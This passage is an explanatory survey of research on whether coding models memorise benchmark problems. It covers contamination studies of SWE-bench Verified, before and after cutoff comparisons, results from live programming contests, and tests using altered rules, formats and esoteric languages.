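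Meeus and colleagues tested four open models on code in five programming languages. They kept only functions that another model judged to contain meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules. OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of these functions, depending on the data and language. The rates were 0.7% to 2.8% for a smaller model from the same family and 0.3% to 0.5% for the two older models. Text comparison and behaviour comparison mostly flagged different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that behaviour comparison flagged. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because they shared only routine code or comments with it.

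These low rates don't show that recall is rare, because they measure only what one late stage of training added, for functions that the earlier version of the model could not already reproduce. Some of the code had also appeared in earlier training, so that earlier version, which serves as the reference, may already have been able to reproduce it. The method would never flag Dijkstra's algorithm, since any reference model can write it. It therefore misses recall of famous code, which matters more for contest problems and standard edge cases than the recall of obscure code that it does find.

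It can also err in the other direction. As Meeus and colleagues acknowledge, the target has trained on more code in general, so it may complete some functions correctly because it is better at programming. Still, the memorised functions had far more near-duplicates in the training data than others did. For Python, functions that the target reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, against 14 for functions that it did not reproduce. The model had apparently learned the logic from many differently worded versions.

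Running the code took two to five minutes per function. A language model that only reads the two functions avoids that run time, and the best one found 68% of the behavioural matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about 2% of the functions in that trial were true matches, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be wrong. Both approaches need saved versions of the model being tested from before and after the training in question, which the developers of closed models do not release.

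### Rewording the task

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used a method that needs neither the training data nor earlier versions of the model. They define memorisation advantage as the gap between a model's performance on an input from its training data and on a similar input that it has not seen:

advantage = |*p*(*y* given *x*) − *p*(*y* given *x*′)|

Here *x* is the seen input, *x*′ the unseen one, and *p* the probability that the model produces the answer *y*. Since outsiders rarely know what a model has seen, the researchers estimated the advantage from how suddenly performance drops when the wording changes. They made five increasingly altered versions of each input, by paraphrasing a description or giving the variables in a program random names. The right answer stayed the same. They then asked the model for three answers to each version, scored them against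 a reference answer, and took the largest drop from one version to the next:

sensitivity = largest value of (score at one step − score at the next step)

Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on the original and its five variants. Its sensitivity is 0.5. If it scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total loss would be the same but the sensitivity would be only 0.1. The idea is that scores drop abruptly when a model relies on memory and the input no longer matches what it stored, but decline gradually when the model understands the problem.

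The study covered 19 benchmarks and eight open models for programming, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

| Task or benchmark | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| StarCoder on APPS (programming problems) | about 0.8 |
| ConDefects (repairing faulty programs) | about 0.7 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Defects4J (repairing faulty programs) | 0.2 to 0.4 |
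| Summarising code | below 0.3 |
| CVEFixes (finding security flaws) | below 0.1 |

StarCoder provides a partial check on the method because its developers disclosed that its training data included both APPS and CodeContests. Its sensitivity was high on APPS, as expected if the method works, but not unusually high on CodeContests. Either the model memorised much less of CodeContests or the method failed to detect it.

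The test-writing result is relevant to whether models recall their tests, but it is hard to interpret. Djiré and colleagues point out that high sensitivity can also mean a model never learned the subject well. They also changed the inputs differently for each task, paraphrasing descriptions for code-writing and renaming variables for test-writing. Replacing a variable's name with a random one removes a real clue about what the program should do, so a careful human tester might also do worse.

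Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues read the low scores for Defects4J as a sign that models generalise from it. But they suggest that a model may also have seen so many copies of the same code that it tolerates small changes around what it remembers. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence against memorisation in the Defects4J experiments described in earlier sections.

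### Asking for the answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model for something it could know only from training. This approach helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI coding assistants. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, then uses hidden tests to check the model's change. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

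OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the other tasks are sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

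Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. Some tests require a detail that the description never mentions, such as a function with a particular name. A model is unlikely to pass these tests by reasoning but may pass if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and the approximate version of the web framework Django that introduced it.

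To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the official fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models reproduced parts of some official fixes or task descriptions, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and produced the official fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing. Much of that fix follows from the hint. The other two examples are stronger evidence of recall because a model could not derive a comment's wording or a line number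 by reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the original code word for word. Gemini was given only a task's number and supplied the old and new patterns for checking usernames, including the line numbers.

Epoch AI blocks network access during its runs and deletes the project's later history so that models cannot look up the official fix. A model could still remember the fix from training.

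OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, or how much this raised the scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often models recalled tasks. The researchers gave models a task's number and a gradually longer part of its description, but no code, and human experts looked for details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, because the 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django might guess. In a separate experiment, disguising the projects' names, layout and code lowered the models' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points, so familiarity probably raises scores on this benchmark.

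Questioning a model directly can show that it remembers something, but a failure to answer proves little, because a different prompt might have worked. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement, and no complete fix reproduced word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because an audit, reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

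Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Outsiders can run some of these checks, but only a model's developer can search its private training data.

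## Do models do worse on problems published after their training?

Outsiders cannot search a private training set, but they can usually look up when a problem was published. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. A model that depends on recall should do well on the older problems and badly on the newer ones.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

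Suppose a model solves 60% of problems published before its training cutoff and 40% of those published after. Contamination could explain the drop, but the newer problems may also be harder.

Comparing old and new problems with the same difficulty rating helps a little to control for difficulty. Codeforces bases these ratings on the results of human contestants. Quan, Yang and colleagues explain in *CodeElo* (2025) that a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000 on first seeing it. But the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a shift in topics could make newer problems harder for a model but not for people.

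A better method gives the same problems to two models with different cutoffs. All the percentages in this table are invented.

| | Problems from before both cutoffs | Between the cutoffs | After both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Newer model | 70 | 65 | 50 |

Only the newer model can have trained on the problems in the middle column. Between the first column and the second, the older model loses 20 points and the newer one loses 5. The difference of these differences is:

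(65 − 70) − (40 − 60) = −5 + 20 = 15 points

This estimates how much the newer model gained from having those problems in its training data. It assumes that harder problems would lower both scores equally, but a stronger model's score may fall less.

The last column tests that assumption, because neither model can have trained on those problems. Both models score 20 points lower there than in the first column, as they should if the assumption holds. If the newer model had scored 65 in the last column too, the formula would give 15 points even where contamination is impossible, and the 15 points in the middle column would probably reflect the newer model's greater skill.

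The method also needs many problems. With 100 problems in each period, each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so even a 15-point difference between periods could be due to chance.

### From GPT-4 to LiveCodeBench Pro

The first well-known test came soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when the engineer Horace He reported that the model solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Later that year, a larger study by Roberts and colleagues, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, found that among Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, the model did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. The study did not find this relation among later problems. A general rise in difficulty would not explain why frequency on GitHub mattered only before the cutoff.

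In 2024, Jain and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding problems from contest sites. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), each problem carries its release date, so anyone can select problems released after a model's cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems released from about September 2023 onward, while several other models' scores stayed fairly steady. If the newer problems were harder, the other models' scores would probably have fallen too, so contamination is the likelier explanation.

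A benchmark with dated problems needs regular additions to keep testing models on problems published after their training. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench, as used in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), covers August 2024 to May 2025, and many current models may have trained on those problems. It has also become too easy. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counts 57 of 80 hard problems from that version as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the strongest models. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026), now archived, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52% on 1 September, and the next six models were within 2.5 points.

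Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder successor to LiveCodeBench, with 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI, for school students). They captured each problem during its contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online. They used Codeforces ratings to sort the problems into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard problems.

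In June 2025, the best model without tools was OpenAI's o4-mini-high. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones in one attempt each. No model solved any of the hard problems.

The results by topic suggest why. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by what it mainly requires. Models did well on problems that can be solved by combining known templates, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to those templates being in the training data. Models did much worse on problems that depend on a single new insight and can then be solved in a few lines. They also struggled with problems that split into many cases, often because they overlooked edge cases.

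Scores have since risen a great deal. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the open model GLM-5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They do not give separate scores for the three tiers, so we can't tell how many hard problems the models solved.

Ratings give a rough idea. The best model in June 2025 had a rating of 2116, and the aggregator page LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. Ratings of this kind imply a chance of solving each problem:

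chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((problem rating − player rating) ÷ 400))

For a problem rated 3000, just below the hard tier, the formula gives a 0.6% chance of solving it at a rating of 2116 and a 34% chance at 2887. If the newer rating is accurate, the model should solve some of the hard tier. But aggregators are a weak source, and the two ratings may be based on different problems, so live contests provide better evidence.

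### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

The problems in a live contest are secret until it begins, so a model that finished training beforehand cannot have seen them. The table lists the main results.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | sixth place | 330 contestants, five of them ahead of the AI |
| ICPC finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | fourth-place team, the last to win gold: 9 |
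| ICPC finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | as above |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points, 5 of 5 problems | runner-up: 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 points | winner: 498.27; gold: 361.12 |

The IOI has six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI's system kept to the same five-hour and 50-submission limits in 2025 and used general models not trained specially for the contest. In 2024, an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal.

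In the ICPC finals, teams of three have five hours to solve 12 problems. They get no partial credit, and each wrong attempt at a problem they later solve adds 20 minutes to their time. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems in 2025. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of them on the first attempt. An experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

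Lin and Cheng (2025) describe Google's result in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Several copies of Gemini proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. The system started ten minutes after the students and would have placed second among them. A similar version also reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals, so performance didn't fall sharply on the new problems, although three contests are too few to detect a modest drop.

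It is less clear how equal the conditions were. Lin and Cheng do not say how much computing power Gemini used, and the ICPC confirmed its solutions without examining the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* repeats OpenAI's statement that it competed under the same conditions as the students. But a comment under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings quotes a statement that OpenAI used a "special AI test environment" with fewer restrictions. Extra computing power would make the comparison with students less fair, but it would not put the problems into the training data.

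ICPC scheduled its 2026 finals for 15 to 20 November in Dubai, and AI results from them had not been widely reported by early December.

The AtCoder contest's problems resemble the ones that Zheng and colleagues found hardest for models in 2025. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, the competitive programmer Psyho describes the contest's problems as demanding a lot of thought but little code. OpenAI's system had no internet access, and its model was comparable to GPT-5.6. It solved three problems quickly, needed about three hours for the fourth, and later solved the fifth, which no human solved. The system used extra computing during the contest, but the article does not give the amount.

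### How NVIDIA's system beat the IOI winner

The NVIDIA team ran its system during the 2026 IOI, without internet access and with the same time and submission limits as the students. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) confirms that Xu Qiwen had the winning human score, 498.27.

For each problem, the system worked in five rounds:

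1. The model wrote up to 200 programs.
2. The system grouped similar programs and chose ten that differed from one another.
3. The contest judge scored those ten on each subtask.
4. The model received the best scores so far and three of the earlier programs, and wrote the next batch.

In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidate programs for each problem, and other programs that generated test inputs. To choose the final answers, the system ran every candidate on 100 legal generated inputs, ranked the candidates with a scoring script the model had written, and submitted the top ten.

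All this took up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips, so Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. After the contest, they ran a simpler version five times, without the special last round. Its scores averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with the lowest just below the human winner's score.

Human scores can also take the place of the older model in a difference of differences. The gold threshold fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, which suggests that the second contest was harder. The simpler version of the system averaged 502.0 on the 2025 problems and 521.72 on those from 2026:

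(521.72 − 502.0) − (361.12 − 438.3) = 19.72 + 77.18 = 96.9 points

The system did relatively better on the new problems, whereas it should have done relatively worse if its 2025 score had depended on contamination. The comparison is rough, since the 2026 runs may have used a better-trained model and the contestants change every year, but it shows no sign of a drop after the cutoff.

### An older model with a better checker

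A model's score on new problems also depends on how it checks its work. Deng and colleagues showed this by running GPT-OSS-120B on the IOI 2026 problems after the contest, with two kinds of feedback. OpenAI released the model in 2025, a year before those problems existed.

In one version, GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten starting programs per problem and revised them using the judge's scores. Each score used one of the 50 permitted submissions, so each program could be submitted at most five times. In the other version, it wrote 50 starting programs for each part of a problem. Arbiter, the trained verifier described earlier, reviewed them and explained their faults without using any submissions. GPT-OSS-120B could revise each program up to five times before the final submission.

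| Version | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Arbiter version before any revision | 240.49 |
| Arbiter version after one round | 356.91 |
| Arbiter version after four rounds | 385.46 |
| Judge feedback | 334.6 |
| Gold threshold | 361.12 |

The expected score is an average over the possible choices of programs to submit. The programs that Deng and colleagues selected scored 390.20 on a public judging site.

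Arbiter may not account for all of the 51-point lead over judge feedback. The version with Arbiter started with many more programs, and Deng and colleagues did not equalize the computing used by the two versions. They also decided how to split problems into parts and divide the submissions among those parts, so the system had some human help. Revision alone can also raise a score. On nine medium problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B's average score rose from 62.8 to 75.9 when it revised its programs without feedback, and to 85.0 when it revised them with Arbiter's verdicts and explanations.

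Still, a low score from a single attempt at new problems is weak evidence that a model can only recall known solutions. GPT-OSS-120B's expected score ranged from well below the gold threshold to above it, with no change to the model's weights.

### New problems, known techniques

A model can't recite the solution to a genuinely new problem, but it may still solve the problem by retrieving a known technique. Zheng and colleagues discuss an example from AtCoder. Given two strings of zeros and ones, the program must find the fewest digits to change in the longer string so that it contains the shorter one.

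For example, if the strings are 10110 and 111, the shorter string fits at three positions. There is one mismatch at each position, so the answer is 1. Checking every position takes too long when both strings have hundreds of thousands of digits. But the mismatch counts can be written as sums of products, and the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, computes all those sums together. A model that had never seen the problem could solve it by recognising this pattern and recalling the technique.

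Training on contest problems gives models many such techniques to recall. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 past problems and fine-tuned a small model on worked solutions to them. Its score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 70.7%, although the team had removed that benchmark's problems from the training set. The model can't have improved by reciting those worked solutions, but the training set could still include older problems that can be solved with the same ideas. The model may have learned standard techniques, better habits of reasoning, or both.

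Retrieval is less likely to explain success on the hardest contest problems. In the 2025 ICPC finals, Gemini solved a problem that none of the 139 university teams solved. The task was to choose how far to open each valve in a network of ducts so that every reservoir filled as quickly as possible. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority and used dynamic programming, which builds an answer from smaller subproblems, to find the best valve settings for any given priorities. It then used the minimax theorem from game theory to reduce the task to finding the right priorities, and found them with a nested search. These tools are all well known, and the students knew many of them, but no team found a combination that worked. This makes synthesis a more plausible explanation here than for the string problem. Gemini could still have taken the idea from an older problem with the same structure, which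 the date of the contest doesn't rule out.

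## Do models still succeed when a familiar problem is altered?

A new contest problem may still be solvable with a known technique. The opposite approach is to take a problem that was almost certainly in the models' training data, change one thing about it and check whether they still solve it. A lower score can mean different things depending on the change.

| What changes | Example | What a lower score could mean |
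|---|---|---|
| Wording | A network problem retold as a story | The model relied on familiar phrases, or the new text is harder to follow |
| Input format or language | A matrix instead of a list, Brainfuck instead of Python | The model knows the method only in its usual form, or the new form is harder to work in |
| Rule | `+` now means subtraction | The model fell back on the old rule, or the new one is confusing |
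| Size | Ten discs instead of three | The model can't carry out the method reliably, or the answer is too long to write |

Each kind of drop has an explanation that does not involve recall, so the useful studies are those that can rule it out. A partial drop is also hard to read, because a model may recall some answers and work out others. Suppose it remembers the answers to a share *r* of the original problems and solves the rest by reasoning, with success rate *s*. Memory is no help on the altered problems, so it scores *s* there:

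original score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

*r* = (original score − altered score) ÷ (1 − altered score)

If the success rate falls from 90% to 60%, *r* = 0.75. On this account, the model recalls three quarters of the original answers, although it could have worked out 60% of them anyway. If the altered problems are also harder, the true share of recalled answers is lower.

### New wording

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) changed both wording and rules. They collected twelve pairs of similar problems, each matching an easy problem with an NP-complete one. NP-complete problems are a large family for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large input. In one pair, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. This is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two, because the colour of one point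 then determines the colours of its neighbours, then of theirs, and so on.

A language model then reworded the statements, for instance by moving them to another field or stating the limits indirectly, until a panel of four other models failed or ten rounds had passed. This produced 2,114 statements averaging 378 words, and twelve models wrote one Python program for each.

Rewording lowered scores by 29.6 points on the easy twins and 19.5 on the hard ones. Some of that drop came from the procedure, which steered towards wordings that the panel of models failed on, and other models will often fail on the same wordings. To check that the problems had not changed, the researchers ran a reference solution on the examples and required a model outside the panel to solve each version. Three students with contest experience also read 480 statements and found 20 that were unfaithful to the original.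 The researchers removed those 20, but at the same error rate there would be about 70 more among the statements that nobody read.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, still solved 94.4% of the easy twins. Recitation can't explain this, because the model must usually have recognised the problem without its name or standard wording. But a model that recognises a disguised two-colouring problem and writes the usual program for it is still retrieving a known solution.

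GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.4% on the hard twins. All twelve models averaged 35.4% on them, compared with 63.8% on the easy twins. A low score could mean that a model mistook the hard twin for the easy one, or that it recognized the hard twin but couldn't solve it. The types of failure are more informative. Runtime errors made up 44.1% of failures on the hard twins, more than any other type, and nearly half of them came from malformed or cut-off code. So about a fifth of all failures on the hard twins had nothing to do with confusing the twins.

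### New formats and new test values

AlgoREval, the benchmark that Maveli and colleagues built to measure retrieval, has 599 tasks based on 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. The prompt names the algorithm, so the model does not have to invent one. Thirteen open models with 7 to 34 billion weights passed 41.2% of the tasks on average. Including two small OpenAI models raises the average to 45.5%. Scores ranged from 12.9% for CodeLlama-34B to 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, so size was a poor guide to performance even among small models.

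Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the drop of more than ten points on matrix inputs, mentioned in the first section. A program that receives a matrix has to scan a whole row to find a point's neighbours and correctly handle the number that marks a missing link, which adds chances for error. Matrix versions also exist for only 10 of the 24 network algorithms, so the averages for the two formats may cover different mixes of algorithms.

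Maveli and colleagues added working programs from GitHub to the prompt, which should have helped if the models failed because they lacked knowledge of the algorithms. The average score barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.9%, though it rose from 12.9% to 16.9% on the 219 hardest tasks for the models. According to an appendix, 168 of the 599 tasks had no matching code, which would dilute the effect, but missing knowledge still looks like a minor cause of the failures. Some errors had little to do with the algorithm. In one task, GPT-4o-mini found the right links in a network but did not sort them.

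In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the expected value in an assertion and had seven models fill it in from the relevant source files, in effect supplying the test's oracle. An automatic tool then changed the test's inputs, ran the test and recorded the new correct value, leaving the rest of the code alone, so that a remembered value would no longer be correct.

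| Model | Original | Rewritten | Loss | Loss when a search tool picked the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 45.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4 | 58.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

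Every model lost accuracy when it had the right files, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all of them rely partly on memorisation. By the formula above, losses of this size would mean that the models recalled between 5% and 19% of the original answers. That estimate is probably too high, because the rewriting tool deliberately made the test cases more complex and looked for edge cases, so the new values may be harder to work out.

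The last column supports the same conclusion. In that column, a search tool chose the files and evidently missed some important ones, since all the scores fell. A remembered answer should help more when the files are incomplete, yet the loss from the alteration nearly disappeared, and one model gained slightly. As with the contest problems, a better control would be to give both versions to a model that finished training before the original tests were published. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table is also weak evidence about current ones.

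### Unfamiliar languages

The most striking drop for frontier models came from changing the programming language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately awkward "esoteric" languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of cells and change the number in the current one. The program `,+.` reads a character, adds one to its code and prints the result. Python has at least 340 times as many public GitHub repositories as any of the five esoteric languages.

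The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid. The model had up to five attempts at each problem and saw the interpreter's output after each one. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, whose instructions consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Many of the models' Whitespace programs contained visible characters and failed before they could run.

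The perfect Python scores show that the problems are not too hard, but the other languages may be. A programmer who can sort a list in Python in a minute might need an afternoon to do it in Brainfuck.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* reported results for the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models worked as coding assistants that could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both models solved every problem in Whitespace.

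In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest assistants often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. These programs used named cells and reusable pieces for arithmetic. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6.

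So the low scores in the first study were weak evidence that these models couldn't reason about an unfamiliar language, because the models lacked a practical way to work in it. The high scores don't prove that they could, either. The algorithms were familiar, and programs that generate Brainfuck have been public for years, so the models may have recalled the idea of writing one. But they still had to build a working generator and find the mistakes in it, which is harder to attribute to memory.

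Weaker assistants did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% over the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although both score within a few points of the leaders on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to use a generator, but 64 when given ready-made helper code. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the code. For Sonnet, at least, the obstacle was building the generator.

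### Changed rules

Changing a rule can give clearer evidence, because a model that recalls the old rule will give a particular wrong answer. Wu and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested GPT-4 and other models on "counterfactual" versions of ordinary tasks. One task used base-9 addition, where 14 + 25 is 40, not 39. In another, positions in a Python list started at one instead of zero. The models often did better than chance but clearly worse than under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues also used simple questions to check that the models had understood each change, so they could distinguish misunderstanding a rule from failing to apply it.

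Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a similar test on a small version of C. The prompt contained the complete rules of the language, and the model had to work out what a program does. In one variant, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones. Across 11 models at or near the frontier at the time, accuracy was up to 90% under normal rules, but it fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with changed rules and more complex programs.

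The two variants are useful controls for each other because both require the model to apply rules from the prompt, but only the swapped symbols have an old meaning that misleads it. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) compared the variants on a simpler task. Small open models only had to predict whether a program would run without error and, if not, which rule it broke. The table gives percentages for short human-written programs under one of the study's two styles of rules.

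| Model | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning in writing | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning in writing | 99 | 81 | 72 |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B handled the new symbols almost perfectly, so it could apply unfamiliar rules. Difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain its 22-point loss on swapped symbols. Under the other style of rules, it lost 27 points with swapped symbols and 10 with new ones. When Ministral wrote out its reasoning, its loss on new symbols fell from 58 points to 8, but its loss on swapped symbols did not shrink. This is consistent with habit, and not just the effort of looking up rules, causing the errors.

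The habit of reading `*` as multiplication might explain most of the loss. Under the swapped rules `*` means division, so `3045 * 0` is a division by zero. Programs with that error made up a sixth of the set, so a model that missed only those would lose about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero dropped, but they had no human comparison, and many programmers would probably miss `3045 * 0` too. The pattern is also limited to a few of the strongest models. Most of the others lost more from new symbols than from swapped ones, which fits difficulty at least as well as habit.

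Maveli and colleagues used another control to test whether a model follows an algorithm's name or its description. They used six network algorithms, such as one that finds the centre of a tree. When the description was right, GPT-OSS-20B wrote a correct program 85% to 92% of the time, whether the name beside it was right, wrong, invented or missing. They then kept the right name and changed one decision rule in the description. The share of programs that did what the real algorithm does fell to 13%, and to zero when the description was more badly corrupted.

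A model that only recalled the algorithm by name would have kept writing the real one. GPT-OSS-20B apparently followed the description instead, which is good evidence against recitation but weaker evidence of synthesis. The scoring compared each program only with the real algorithm, so some of the "failures" may have been muddled programs that matched neither version. The model could also have recognised the six algorithms from a correct description, because all of them are standard, although Maveli and colleagues call them novel.

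Larger models still confuse a problem with a better-known one that resembles it. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a routing problem that does not require visiting every city. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote programs that forced the route through all of them, as in the travelling salesman problem. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) gives an example from HumanEval. The function must report whether a string of brackets contains a nested pair, so `[[]][[` should return true. Models mistook this for the textbook exercise of checking whether brackets balance, which would return false for that string.

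Such mistakes are stronger evidence of recall than a low score is, because a confused model would rarely give the old answer by chance. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and found that the models often confidently repeated the remembered solution when it was no longer correct. An answer of [1,3] to the interval-merging twin would be the same kind of error. But it would count against the model only if the prompt had stated the twin's rule clearly, since it is reasonable to assume the usual convention unless told otherwise.

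### Larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of varying size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Past that point, they also wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were harder. Many readers took this as proof that the models only imitate reasoning.

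The first objection was length. With *N* discs, the shortest solution has 2^*N* − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The models had to write them all out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows how small errors add up. If each token is right with probability *p*, an answer of *T* tokens is entirely right with probability

*p*^*T*

If each token is correct with independent probability *p*, the chance of getting all 10,000 tokens right is just under 37% when *p* is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when *p* is 0.999. The *Comment* argues that long answers need not fail, because models can recognize their limits and change their approach. For example, a model that stops and describes the pattern gets no credit from a grader that requires every move.

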